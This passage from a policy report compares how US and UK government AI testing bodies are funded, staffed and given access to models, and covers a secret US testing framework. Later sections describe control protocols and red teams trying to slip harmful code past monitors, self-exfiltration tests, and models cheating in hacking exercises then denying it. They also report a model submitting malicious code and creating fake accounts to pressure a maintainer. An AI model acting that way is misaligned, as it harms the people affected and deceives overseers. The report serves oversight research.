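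Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already drafted a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. The bill would authorise $100 million for the centre, move it out of NIST and have it license the independent organisations that audit AI models. Transformer reported that the draft had almost no chance of passing in that Congress because it included a provision overriding state AI laws, and most Democrats thought the provision too broad.

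Outside government, IFP argues for more money mainly by pointing to cyberattacks. It begins with the 2026 release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which could carry out large attacks with little human help, and the government's hurried response. IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do all the work the administration has given it. A limited version, with basic tests and standards, would cost $26 million, close to what NIST requested.

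In IFP's costings, the full version of the centre would have a small team to work with DARPA on interpretability, control and robustness. The limited version would have no such team but would still test new models for weapons and cyber risks. This is a think tank's estimate, not a government decision, but it shows how alignment research could lose out without any official deciding against it. If the centre first pays for the tests named in its mandate, a tight budget may run out before it can fund other work.

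Even in the full version, IFP assigned few staff to some hard research problems. It noted that work on detecting backdoors and resisting attacks could use many more people, but that much of it could happen outside government. The same might be true of alignment research. Companies and universities also do this research, so a low government budget for a subject does not prove that nobody is working on it.

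The Federation of American Scientists published a more ambitious plan, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which proposes an annual budget of $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up the enlarged centre, including a secure computing facility. Like that of the official documents, the memo's argument starts with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but it also includes loss of human control. The proposed tests cover models' dangerous capabilities as well as their goals and behaviour, such as deception and power-seeking.

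FAS also suggested that 40–60% of the staff do technical research, including evaluations, alignment and interpretability. Another 25–35% would work on security, including misuse, and the rest would work in policy and support. Unlike NIST's request, this staffing plan explicitly includes alignment. Alignment would not necessarily get more people than misuse, though, because the research group would also build evaluations, many of which could test for weapons skills.

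| Proposal | Annual budget | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, request for 2027 | $27 million | Cyber, chemical and biological threats; Chinese models |
| House of Representatives, AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Misuse, cyber and CBRN threats; foreign competition |
| Obernolte and Trahan, draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | Safety of advanced models; oversight of auditors |
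| IFP | $26 million (limited) or $84 million (full) | Autonomous cyberattacks; other threats to national security |
| FAS | $67–155 million, plus set-up costs | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |

Only FAS used loss of control as a main reason to spend more. The others may have chosen their arguments to suit their audience as much as to reflect their own worries, since people seeking money from this administration and a Republican House had good reason to emphasise threats that both already recognised. A centre funded on those grounds could still use some of the money to study how models behave, but its managers would have to report results on the threats they had promised to address.

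### Britain's security package

Britain increased AISI's budget in October 2026 as part of the plan in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute will receive an additional £120 million, twice its planned annual budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The government also promised £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab. It argued that Britain would benefit economically from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats".

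Hürriyet Daily News linked the package to concern about security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If so, the behaviour of AI systems helped prompt a package that the government described largely in terms of cyber and biological threats. The phrase "emerging AI-enabled threats" is vague enough to include runaway agents but doesn't mention them.

EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts funding for four security programmes at £415 million, including £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield. Those two bodies and the biosecurity lab, all devoted to cyber or biological threats, account for £230 million, almost twice the addition to AISI. OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide the lab with resources worth up to a combined £200 million.

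The biosecurity lab is a clearer example of spending on one kind of danger than better cyber defences, which protect against rogue AI agents as well as criminals. AISI could spend its £120 million on any part of its remit, including alignment, so the package doesn't show that misuse received most of the new money for research on advanced AI.

### Testing by other agencies

Both governments also pay for security work outside their main testing bodies. In November 2024, three months before they renamed AISI, British ministers launched a Laboratory for AI Security Research, with an initial £8 million, to assess AI's effects on national security. Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* lists AISI among the laboratory's partners, along with the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence laboratory.

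In the United States, the centre leads a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS, which brings together specialists from its member agencies to help evaluate advanced models. NIST's March presentation lists the other members as the energy, homeland security and war departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. This makes sense because a small civilian office can't easily keep its own nuclear weapons experts, or the classified information they need. IFP also expects the centre to develop CBRN tests with the energy or homeland security departments.

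The centre's budget therefore understates how much the federal government spends on testing AI for weapons and cyber risks. The size of the gap is unclear because there appears to be no public total for the energy and defence agencies' share. Weapons testing can draw on the staff and laboratories of large, well-funded departments. DARPA could offer similar help with interpretability and control, but its job is to fund research, and it is not a member of the taskforce.

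### What the job titles show

In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited software engineers, AI researchers and measurement specialists to apply to the US centre. The only subject experts it names are "cyber experts, biosecurity experts, computational and structural biologists". It also describes evaluations of models' abilities in chemistry, biology and hacking, such as finding software flaws and designing biological molecules.

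The notice does not mention alignment or loss of control. The closest tasks are detecting backdoors and attacking AI agents to find their weaknesses, both of which NIST lists under security. An alignment researcher could have applied as an AI research scientist, or through the notice's open invitation to anyone with "a passion for AI", but unlike a biosecurity expert, they would have had to guess whether the centre wanted their kind of work.

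Weapons and cyber testing is only one of the notice's six groups of projects. The others are AI security, voluntary standards, the state of AI at home and abroad, measurement methods, and AI's performance in real workplaces. The centre's focus areas in the March presentation are broader, and include promoting the adoption of American AI and tracking competition with China. If alignment work was short of staff, commercial and diplomatic work may have competed with it for people as much as misuse work did.

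NIST's 2027 budget request lists 34 new posts for the centre by title, which makes a rough count possible.

| Type of post | Number |
|---|---|
| AI research, engineering and evaluation, with no risk named | 16 |
| Computer science, data and IT | 8 |
| Standards, management and support | 6 |
| Offensive cyber specialists | 2 |
| Physical scientists | 2 |
| Posts with alignment or oversight in the title | 0 |

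Only the two cyber specialists have titles that tie them to a particular danger. The physical scientists might work on either chemical weapons or measurement. Almost half the posts are for AI researchers, engineers and evaluators, who could test both a model's hacking skill and its honesty. The list suggests that NIST thought offensive hacking needed its own specialists, and it includes no equivalent post for alignment. It doesn't show that most new staff would work on misuse.

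It also leaves out most of the money. Pay and benefits for the new staff come to about $5.1 million in the first year, less than a third of the $16 million increase. Much of the rest is for research contracts, equipment and other services, and the request does not break that spending down by risk either.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and Transformer puts its total staff at over three times the US centre's. Of the seven example research areas on its website, two, cyber misuse and safeguards, mainly concern misuse. Three others, alignment, control and autonomy, concern the behaviour of AI systems, including whether they could copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. The other two, human influence and societal resilience, cover wider effects on people. By this count, AISI gives slightly more attention to the behaviour of AI systems than to misuse.

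In a parliamentary answer in October 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the government in the House of Lords, gave a different list of AISI's subjects: "cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse, and risks from autonomous systems". Three of these four are mainly about misuse. The website's examples omit chemistry and biology, although AISI tests models in both, and the minister's list omits alignment research. Neither list gives the number of people working on each subject, so a subject with a large team looks the same as one with two researchers.

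AISI also has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers, some of it for alignment, so counting only its own staff understates the alignment work it supports. A useful breakdown would need to cover grants and computing as well as staff, and include the rule used to classify work that serves several purposes, such as hacking tests.

The American bill would produce part of such a record by requiring the Commerce Department to send Congress an annual report on the centre's budget, goals, priorities and any staffing gaps. The report wouldn't have to break down spending by risk, but a committee could use it to press for those figures. FAS proposed a stronger check, an assessment after three years by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

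### Changes at the top

The US centre lost two directors in the first seven months of 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

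Raman was still doing both jobs in November, when the Associated Press also reported departures among the centre's staff. There is little sign that a dispute over misuse and alignment caused the turnover, since the reported objection to Burns concerned a former employer. Still, an acting head who also runs a large agency has less time to argue for work outside the mandate, and a weak centre is likely to keep to the tasks its superiors have already named.

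OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and backing, even though the centre may test its models. A company might want a stronger centre because it values expert tests, or because it would rather deal with one federal body than many regulators. Either way, industry opposition alone doesn't explain the centre's small budget.

AISI's leadership also changed, though less abruptly. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Beaumont's appointment fitted the new emphasis on security, but the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University.

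In July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband DSIT, AISI's parent department, although AISI's website still described the institute as part of DSIT at the end of November. Computer Weekly reported that members of the House of Lords were worried about the disruption. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of advanced AI models, and asked for assurances that AISI could keep up its momentum. The extra £120 million three months later suggests that ministers still supported the institute.

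The American centre's best-known alignment specialist is Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. In July 2026 Transformer described him as the centre's head of AI safety, although the centre had by then dropped "Safety" from its name. The centre therefore had senior expertise in alignment, even though its hiring notice didn't ask for any. His position doesn't show how many people worked on alignment with him, or how much of his time went to testing models for weapons and cyber risks.

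## What do the testing agreements with AI companies cover?

AISI and the US centre rely on voluntary agreements with AI companies for the models they test, and the terms of those agreements affect which tests are possible. A team that gets a model two weeks before launch, with its refusals switched off, can measure how well the model hacks but will struggle to find out how it behaves over months of ordinary work.

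### The American agreements

The US centre announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gives the centre access to its major new models before and after public release. The centre and the companies also planned joint research on evaluating "capabilities and safety risks" and reducing those risks. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) points out, so a company could withhold a model without breaching a contract.

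NIST described the risks it would test for only as "a range of risk areas", a phrase broad enough to cover both weapons tests and propensity evaluations. It also planned to work closely with AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced further agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes much the same access as before, with tests before release, more tests afterwards and joint research. The stated purpose is narrower. NIST had written of safety in 2024, but now wrote of national security and "AI security", and added that the agreements would help the government understand international competition in AI. It also said it had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan.

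The renegotiation is fairly good evidence that the new priorities affected the testing agreements, because the terms changed after the mandate did. But NIST described both sets of agreements only in general terms, without reproducing the texts, so the 2024 memoranda may have dealt mostly with misuse in practice, and the 2026 versions may still allow tests for deception.

NIST gave more practical detail the second time, saying that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. This is essential for CBRN tests, because testers can't learn much about a model's knowledge of nerve agents if it refuses to discuss them. Propensity evaluations, by contrast, are most informative when run on the version the public will use, because removing a model's refusals may change its other behaviour too. Testers would also want to watch the model doing realistic work that it doesn't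 recognise as a test. The agreements allow for such evaluations, since companies don't always remove the safeguards and the centre can keep testing after release.

Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, which helps when the tests draw on nuclear or intelligence secrets but makes the results harder to publish.

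### Britain's arrangements

Google DeepMind has worked with AISI on testing its most capable models since November 2023, according to the company's own account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). On 11 December 2025, the company and AISI announced two new memoranda.

The broader agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), also covers public services and scientific research. AISI is to get "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models, but the memorandum doesn't define "priority" or set how long before release AISI should receive a model. The company will also exchange information with AISI on signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and emerging security risks. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it runs for 36 months.

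The second memorandum is a research agreement between the company and AISI. Google DeepMind will share models, data and ideas, and the two will publish joint reports. Isaac and Larter list three subjects:

- **Monitoring a model's reasoning.** Many models write out a "chain of thought" while they work on a problem. An overseer can read it for signs that the model is planning something its users don't want.
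- **Social and emotional effects.** "Socioaffective misalignment" means behaviour that is bad for people's wellbeing even though the model is technically following instructions.
- **Economic effects.** Researchers will simulate real-world tasks to help predict AI's long-term influence on the labour market.

UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions only the first and last of the three as initial subjects. In its review of the year, UK AISI grouped all three under "alignment-relevant questions". That label fits labour-market research only loosely, but reading a model's reasoning is clearly a form of oversight.

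None of the three subjects concerns weapons or hacking. AISI made this agreement with Google DeepMind ten months after ministers put "Security" in its name, so the new emphasis did not stop it from seeking a company's data for alignment research. A research agreement is still weaker than a test before release, and Google DeepMind did not promise to let AISI check any particular model for deception before launching it.

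| Agreement | Access | Risks or subjects named | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Major new models, before and after release | "A range of risk areas" | No terms announced |
| US centre with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Models before and after release, often without safeguards | National security capabilities and risks | No terms announced; classified testing possible |
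| DSIT with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" for AISI | Safety, security and societal resilience | No terms in the memorandum |
| AISI with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Models, data and ideas for research | Monitoring of reasoning, wellbeing, economic effects | Joint reports planned |

### What the two bodies tested

In November 2024, AISI and the US centre published the first detailed public account of a test under these arrangements. They had jointly examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and given the company their findings before it released the model on 22 October. The summary they published four weeks later, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, covers four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards.

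The two teams ran separate tests. They asked the model questions, gave it tools and a task to complete as an agent, had scientists watch it work, and tried to break its safeguards. For comparison, they ran the same tests on the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o.

| Area | US centre's result | AISI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Similar to the other models and mostly well below human experts; sometimes above them when given specialist software | Not published |
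| Hacking | Solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges (best other model: 35%) | Solved 36% of "apprentice"-level tasks (best other model: 29%) |
| Software and AI development | Scored 57% at improving other AI models, where 100% is the best that people achieved (best other model: 48%) | Solved 66% of software tasks (64%) and 47% of general reasoning tasks (35%) |
| Safeguards | Publicly known jailbreaks worked in most cases | Public and private jailbreaks routinely worked |

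Some of these gaps are very small. The difference between 32.5% and 35% on the 40 American hacking challenges is one challenge, and the testers warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. They called all the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

The first three areas tested capabilities and the fourth tested protection against malicious users, so the joint test did not include a propensity evaluation. Skill at AI development is relevant to loss of control, because a system that can improve other AI models might one day speed up progress beyond what people can supervise. But the test measured how well the model did the work people gave it, not whether it would do such work against their wishes.

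The test also reflected the state of AI in late 2024, when models failed most of the hacking challenges and fears about their independent behaviour rested largely on forecasts. By 2026, agents could work alone for much longer, which made the missing tests of independent behaviour more important.

In 2025 both bodies worked on safeguards again. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how each examined several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic credits the two bodies with finding weaknesses that it then fixed. This work, done under the company's separate agreements with the two governments, was useful against misuse.

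UK AISI focused on capability in its published test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports further progress on exercises where a model must find a hidden flag, and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

The US centre published little about American models in this period. In early June 2026, the only model evaluations from 2025 and 2026 on NIST's list of the centre's publications were of systems from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the centre did not need an agreement to test them. By May, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Most of its testing is therefore unpublished, and some of those tests may have examined propensities.

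Other published work did include propensity evaluations, such as AISI's study of cheating in its hacking exercises and the US centre's research on the same problem. In these cases, tests originally designed with misuse in mind gave researchers evidence about misalignment. This suggests that the two kinds of testing do not always compete, although a hacking exercise can reveal only the bad behaviour it provokes.

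### The scheme under Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 the American government added a second route to testing, with a different set of agencies in charge. Under the order, which the White House issued on 2 June, the scheme works in five steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified way of measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and set the threshold for a covered frontier model.
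2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is still building passes the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the War Department.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
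5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These organisations use the model early, to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as banks and power networks.

The developer can then release the model more widely. The order explicitly rules out any compulsory licence or approval. The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the government could finish its tests some time before the general release. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days.

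The Commerce Department has a consulting role in designing the scheme, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult it about a particular model. The US centre employs people who know about alignment, but it has no guaranteed say in which models the government chooses to examine more closely.

The order did not cancel the centre's agreements, so a company could still give a new model to the NSA for hacking tests and to the centre for tests on biology or anything else. The practical effect is harder to judge. Companies have limited time before a launch, and they may prioritise a classified process backed by the White House over a voluntary arrangement with a small office.

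It was unclear how voluntary the scheme would be even before its design was finished. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

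The government had taken a blunter measure against Anthropic two weeks earlier. It restricted access to the company's models ten days after the order and three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the restriction to concern about technologies essential to national security and a disagreement over a possible jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. RUSI sees a wider shift in which decisions about who may use these models move out of open politics.

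The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. That goes further than the order's text, which cannot by itself force a company to submit a model. But the government had used its other powers to control releases that summer, and a company deciding whether to volunteer would have known this. In the published accounts, the pressure was about security and misuse. Equally strong concern about a model's own behaviour might have led to similar pressure, though the order gives officials no test that would reveal such a problem.

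### The centre stops publishing

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the US centre was told to pause public reports on its model reviews a week after Trump signed the order. The pause was to last while agencies put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The centre could still evaluate models internally and work with other agencies.

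The instruction came as concern grew that people might use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bureaucratic rivalry may have contributed. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, and the Journal presents the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The pause applied to reviews of models in general, so a concern about misuse also stopped the centre from publishing what it learned about other risks. The reported instruction made no exception for findings on how often a model ignores its instructions, which would give a bioweapon maker very little help. But the centre had published hardly anything of that kind about named American models. The immediate loss was therefore mostly of capability results and comparisons with Chinese systems, and the loss of future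 propensity results is hypothetical.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers build on the centre's work, and that the centre's reports of serious security flaws in DeepSeek's models let American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical, and asked that the two bodies work together and that the centre publish "to the extent possible".

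Budd justifies the request by citing competition with China and the health of American research, and does not mention alignment. But research on models' behaviour would also have benefited if officials had granted the request.

### A secret framework

On 3 August a White House official announced that agencies had met their 1 August deadline for designing the scheme. Stanciuc reported that officials were already discussing the next steps.

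The White House had still not published the resulting framework on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that officials had not disclosed what measures they would use or when companies would start using the framework. Officials also would not say who had seen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

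Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that large developers had by then read the rules, that open-source developers were mostly left out, and that a coalition from left and right wanted the rules made public. Large developers can plan their launches around rules that small firms without access can't prepare for.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued at the start of September, according to Allen (2026), writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The complaint called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

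The first response came quickly, in mid-September, when the White House science office released 132 pages with almost everything of substance blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions.

The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. Protect Democracy wanted the text of the framework, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which companies could join GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite the September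 agreement.

Along with its refusal, the government had to provide an index of what it was withholding. The index lists a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under three exemptions, which broadly protect classified information, information that another law keeps confidential, and internal or legally privileged communications. The exemption for communications usually protects drafts and advice better than finished policy, so the government may have to rely more on the other two.

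### The arguments over secrecy

Officials have good reasons to hide parts of a hacking test. Developers could train a model to do well or badly on published questions, and a hostile government would learn from published results which models were worth stealing and which kinds of attack those models could carry out. Budd argued for publication but listed among the dangers the theft of American technology and attempts to corrupt models through malicious prompts or poisoned training data.

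AISI also withheld its biology results from the joint test of 2024, and few people would want it to publish what a model knows about dangerous pathogens. But the two institutes named the four areas they had tested, explained their methods and described the limits of the results, so readers could see that the tests had not covered deception. Nobody outside the government and the companies given the preview can check whether the 2026 framework covers deception.

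The most specific criticism comes from Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu points out that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. There are no public criteria for trusted partners, so a company the government rejects cannot tell why. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. They already have secure facilities and defence contracts, and don't depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. These changes would take extra time and resources, but would keep the tests themselves secret.

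Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, makes a broader argument in a comment quoted by Marcus. When only a few powerful officials and companies know the rules, she says, the result is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", as well as avoidable mistakes. Such mistakes can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. An agency that examines only hacking may miss a gap that an alignment specialist would spot in a few minutes.

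Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise that would keep the detailed benchmarks classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the scheme applies to them. Classifying the benchmarks seems right, because secrecy protects test questions and dangerous results. There is much less security reason to withhold a list of the risks under test, the start date or the rules for choosing partners, which outsiders would need to judge whether the scheme covers anything besides hacking.

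### Who tests first

Both governments rely on the same few American companies, so a decision in Washington can cut off AISI's access. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British institute.

An explanation emerged two weeks later. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), drawing on reporting by Politico, says the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, through Cairncross's office, to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A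 British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, so AISI could not sign up as a customer after its release. The company said it was working with the government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

The US government has a reasonable security argument for testing first. A model that finds unknown flaws in software could expose American networks, and the government might want time to make repairs before anyone else, even an ally, has the model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, sets the request in the context of White House worries about cyber risks. But the American and British governments had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet side by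 side in 2024, so testing in sequence was not the only way to cooperate.

The request probably mattered more for misalignment testing than for misuse testing. American agencies could still test the model's hacking skill, which was the purpose of their new framework. AISI had a wider remit that included alignment and control, and it was more likely than the American agencies to examine a model's behaviour and publish the result. Delaying its work therefore put at risk testing that the American framework did not require. How much was lost is uncertain, because AISI might have run only cyber tests on Mythos 5.1, as it did in its published evaluation of Mythos Preview.

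The restriction seems to have been brief. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed it and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The White House and the companies did not immediately comment. AISI's access still depends on the companies' goodwill and on the US government not objecting, because ministers can't compel access under a British memorandum that isn't legally binding.

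## What did governments do about alignment and oversight, and what did they leave out?

Less than six months after the British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name, it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. AISI has also tested whether models sabotage safety research, cheat in exercises and act in ways that monitors can catch. The United States has published much less on alignment, and neither government regularly examines how AI companies use their own models before release.

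### AISI's work on loss of control

According to AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, its Safeguards Analysis team researches remedies for misuse, while separate Control and Alignment teams research remedies for loss of control. The work is split because misuse safeguards were not designed to withstand a model that is deliberately trying to get round them.

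Control research looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned. Researchers design a "control protocol", a set of precautions for a particular job. For example, a weaker but more trusted model might read every change a coding agent proposes and pass the most suspicious ones to a human auditor. A red team then builds a stand-in for a misaligned model and tries to get harmful code past the trusted model and the auditor. The results are more reliable when the exercise is more realistic, so AISI wants its mock environments to resemble the code and infrastructure of leading AI companies. It also wants to know how accurately people can audit suspicious behaviour when short of time.

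AISI does not expect control to work indefinitely, because human auditors will be unable to keep up with sufficiently capable models. It therefore does alignment research, looking for ways to give models the right aims in training. One problem is how to reward good behaviour on tasks that people can't efficiently judge. A proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides between them, on the theory that a flaw is easier to see once an opponent has pointed it out. Another problem is how to make sure that small errors left over from training don't combine to subvert what people intended.

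AISI advertised for scientists and engineers in all three teams, but the only specialists the US centre named in its notice were cyber and biology experts.

AISI's *Our Research Agenda* still puts misuse first. Its six areas of risk begin with cyber misuse, "dual-use science" and criminal misuse. Autonomous systems come fourth, and even that entry lists "the misuse of AI systems escalating out of control" before systems that take harmful action without meaningful oversight.

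The agenda describes substantial work on autonomy. AISI built a benchmark of 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one evaluation, the model has to smuggle out a set of weights while doing a legitimate job, without another AI model noticing. These evaluations measure capability, but the team also aims to study how prone models are to severely misaligned actions, such as trying to escape human control permanently.

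### The Alignment Project

The government announced the Alignment Project, a fund led by AISI, on 30 July 2025. More than £15 million was available, according to the press release *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million, five times the limit for grants from AISI's earlier Challenge Fund. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and private investors could back start-ups working on alignment.

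Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". Peter Kyle, the minister who had renamed the institute, said alignment had been central to AISI's work since the first day, though he had said much the same about security five months earlier.

By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million. AISI awarded the first grants that month, to 60 projects in eight countries, and planned a second round for the summer. The government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, put OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million but gave no figure for Microsoft or the other new backers.

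The Alignment Project lists its supporters but not how much each one gave. They include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Australia's AI Safety Institute, and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The companies on the list are OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and Anthropic, and most of the remaining supporters are philanthropic or investment funds.

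The companies' share can only be roughly estimated. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the growth since the launch. If the total counts AWS's credits at full value, OpenAI and AWS together supplied almost two-fifths of it. The Canadian and Australian contributions are unknown, as is the amount from British taxpayers.

The £27 million therefore doesn't measure what Britain spends on alignment. It also covers at least two rounds of grants, whereas AISI's own budget was £66 million for 2025–26 alone. Even so, AISI leads the fund, its scientists mentor the researchers, and ministers promoted it at an international summit. This is evidence that Britain did not give up on alignment when it renamed the institute.

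The companies' money could compromise independence, since AISI tests some of the same companies' models. The risk is probably smaller for research grants than it would be for evaluations, because a grant to a university does not clear any product for release. A company could still influence which problems researchers study. The fund's more basic limit as a response to present risks is that it pays for methods that may take years to mature, so ministers cannot use it to find out whether next month's model will behave safely.

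### Tests of how models behave

AISI needs propensity evaluations for that. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes one in which a model acts as a research assistant inside a leading AI company, and testers look for signs that it is sabotaging safety research. AISI chose this setting because a misaligned assistant there could undermine work meant to keep later systems safe.

AISI tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. It found "initial evidence against" the pre-release model having propensities that would make sabotage likely. AISI cautioned that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident of escaping detection, or only after a trigger that the test did not contain. The test also used few scenarios and covered no route to harm other than sabotaging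 research.

Most of the five models that cheated in AISI's hacking exercises did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). This matters for oversight because asking an agent what it did is the easiest way to find out.

During an AISI hacking exercise in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, according to AISI. The incident caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and it was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models.

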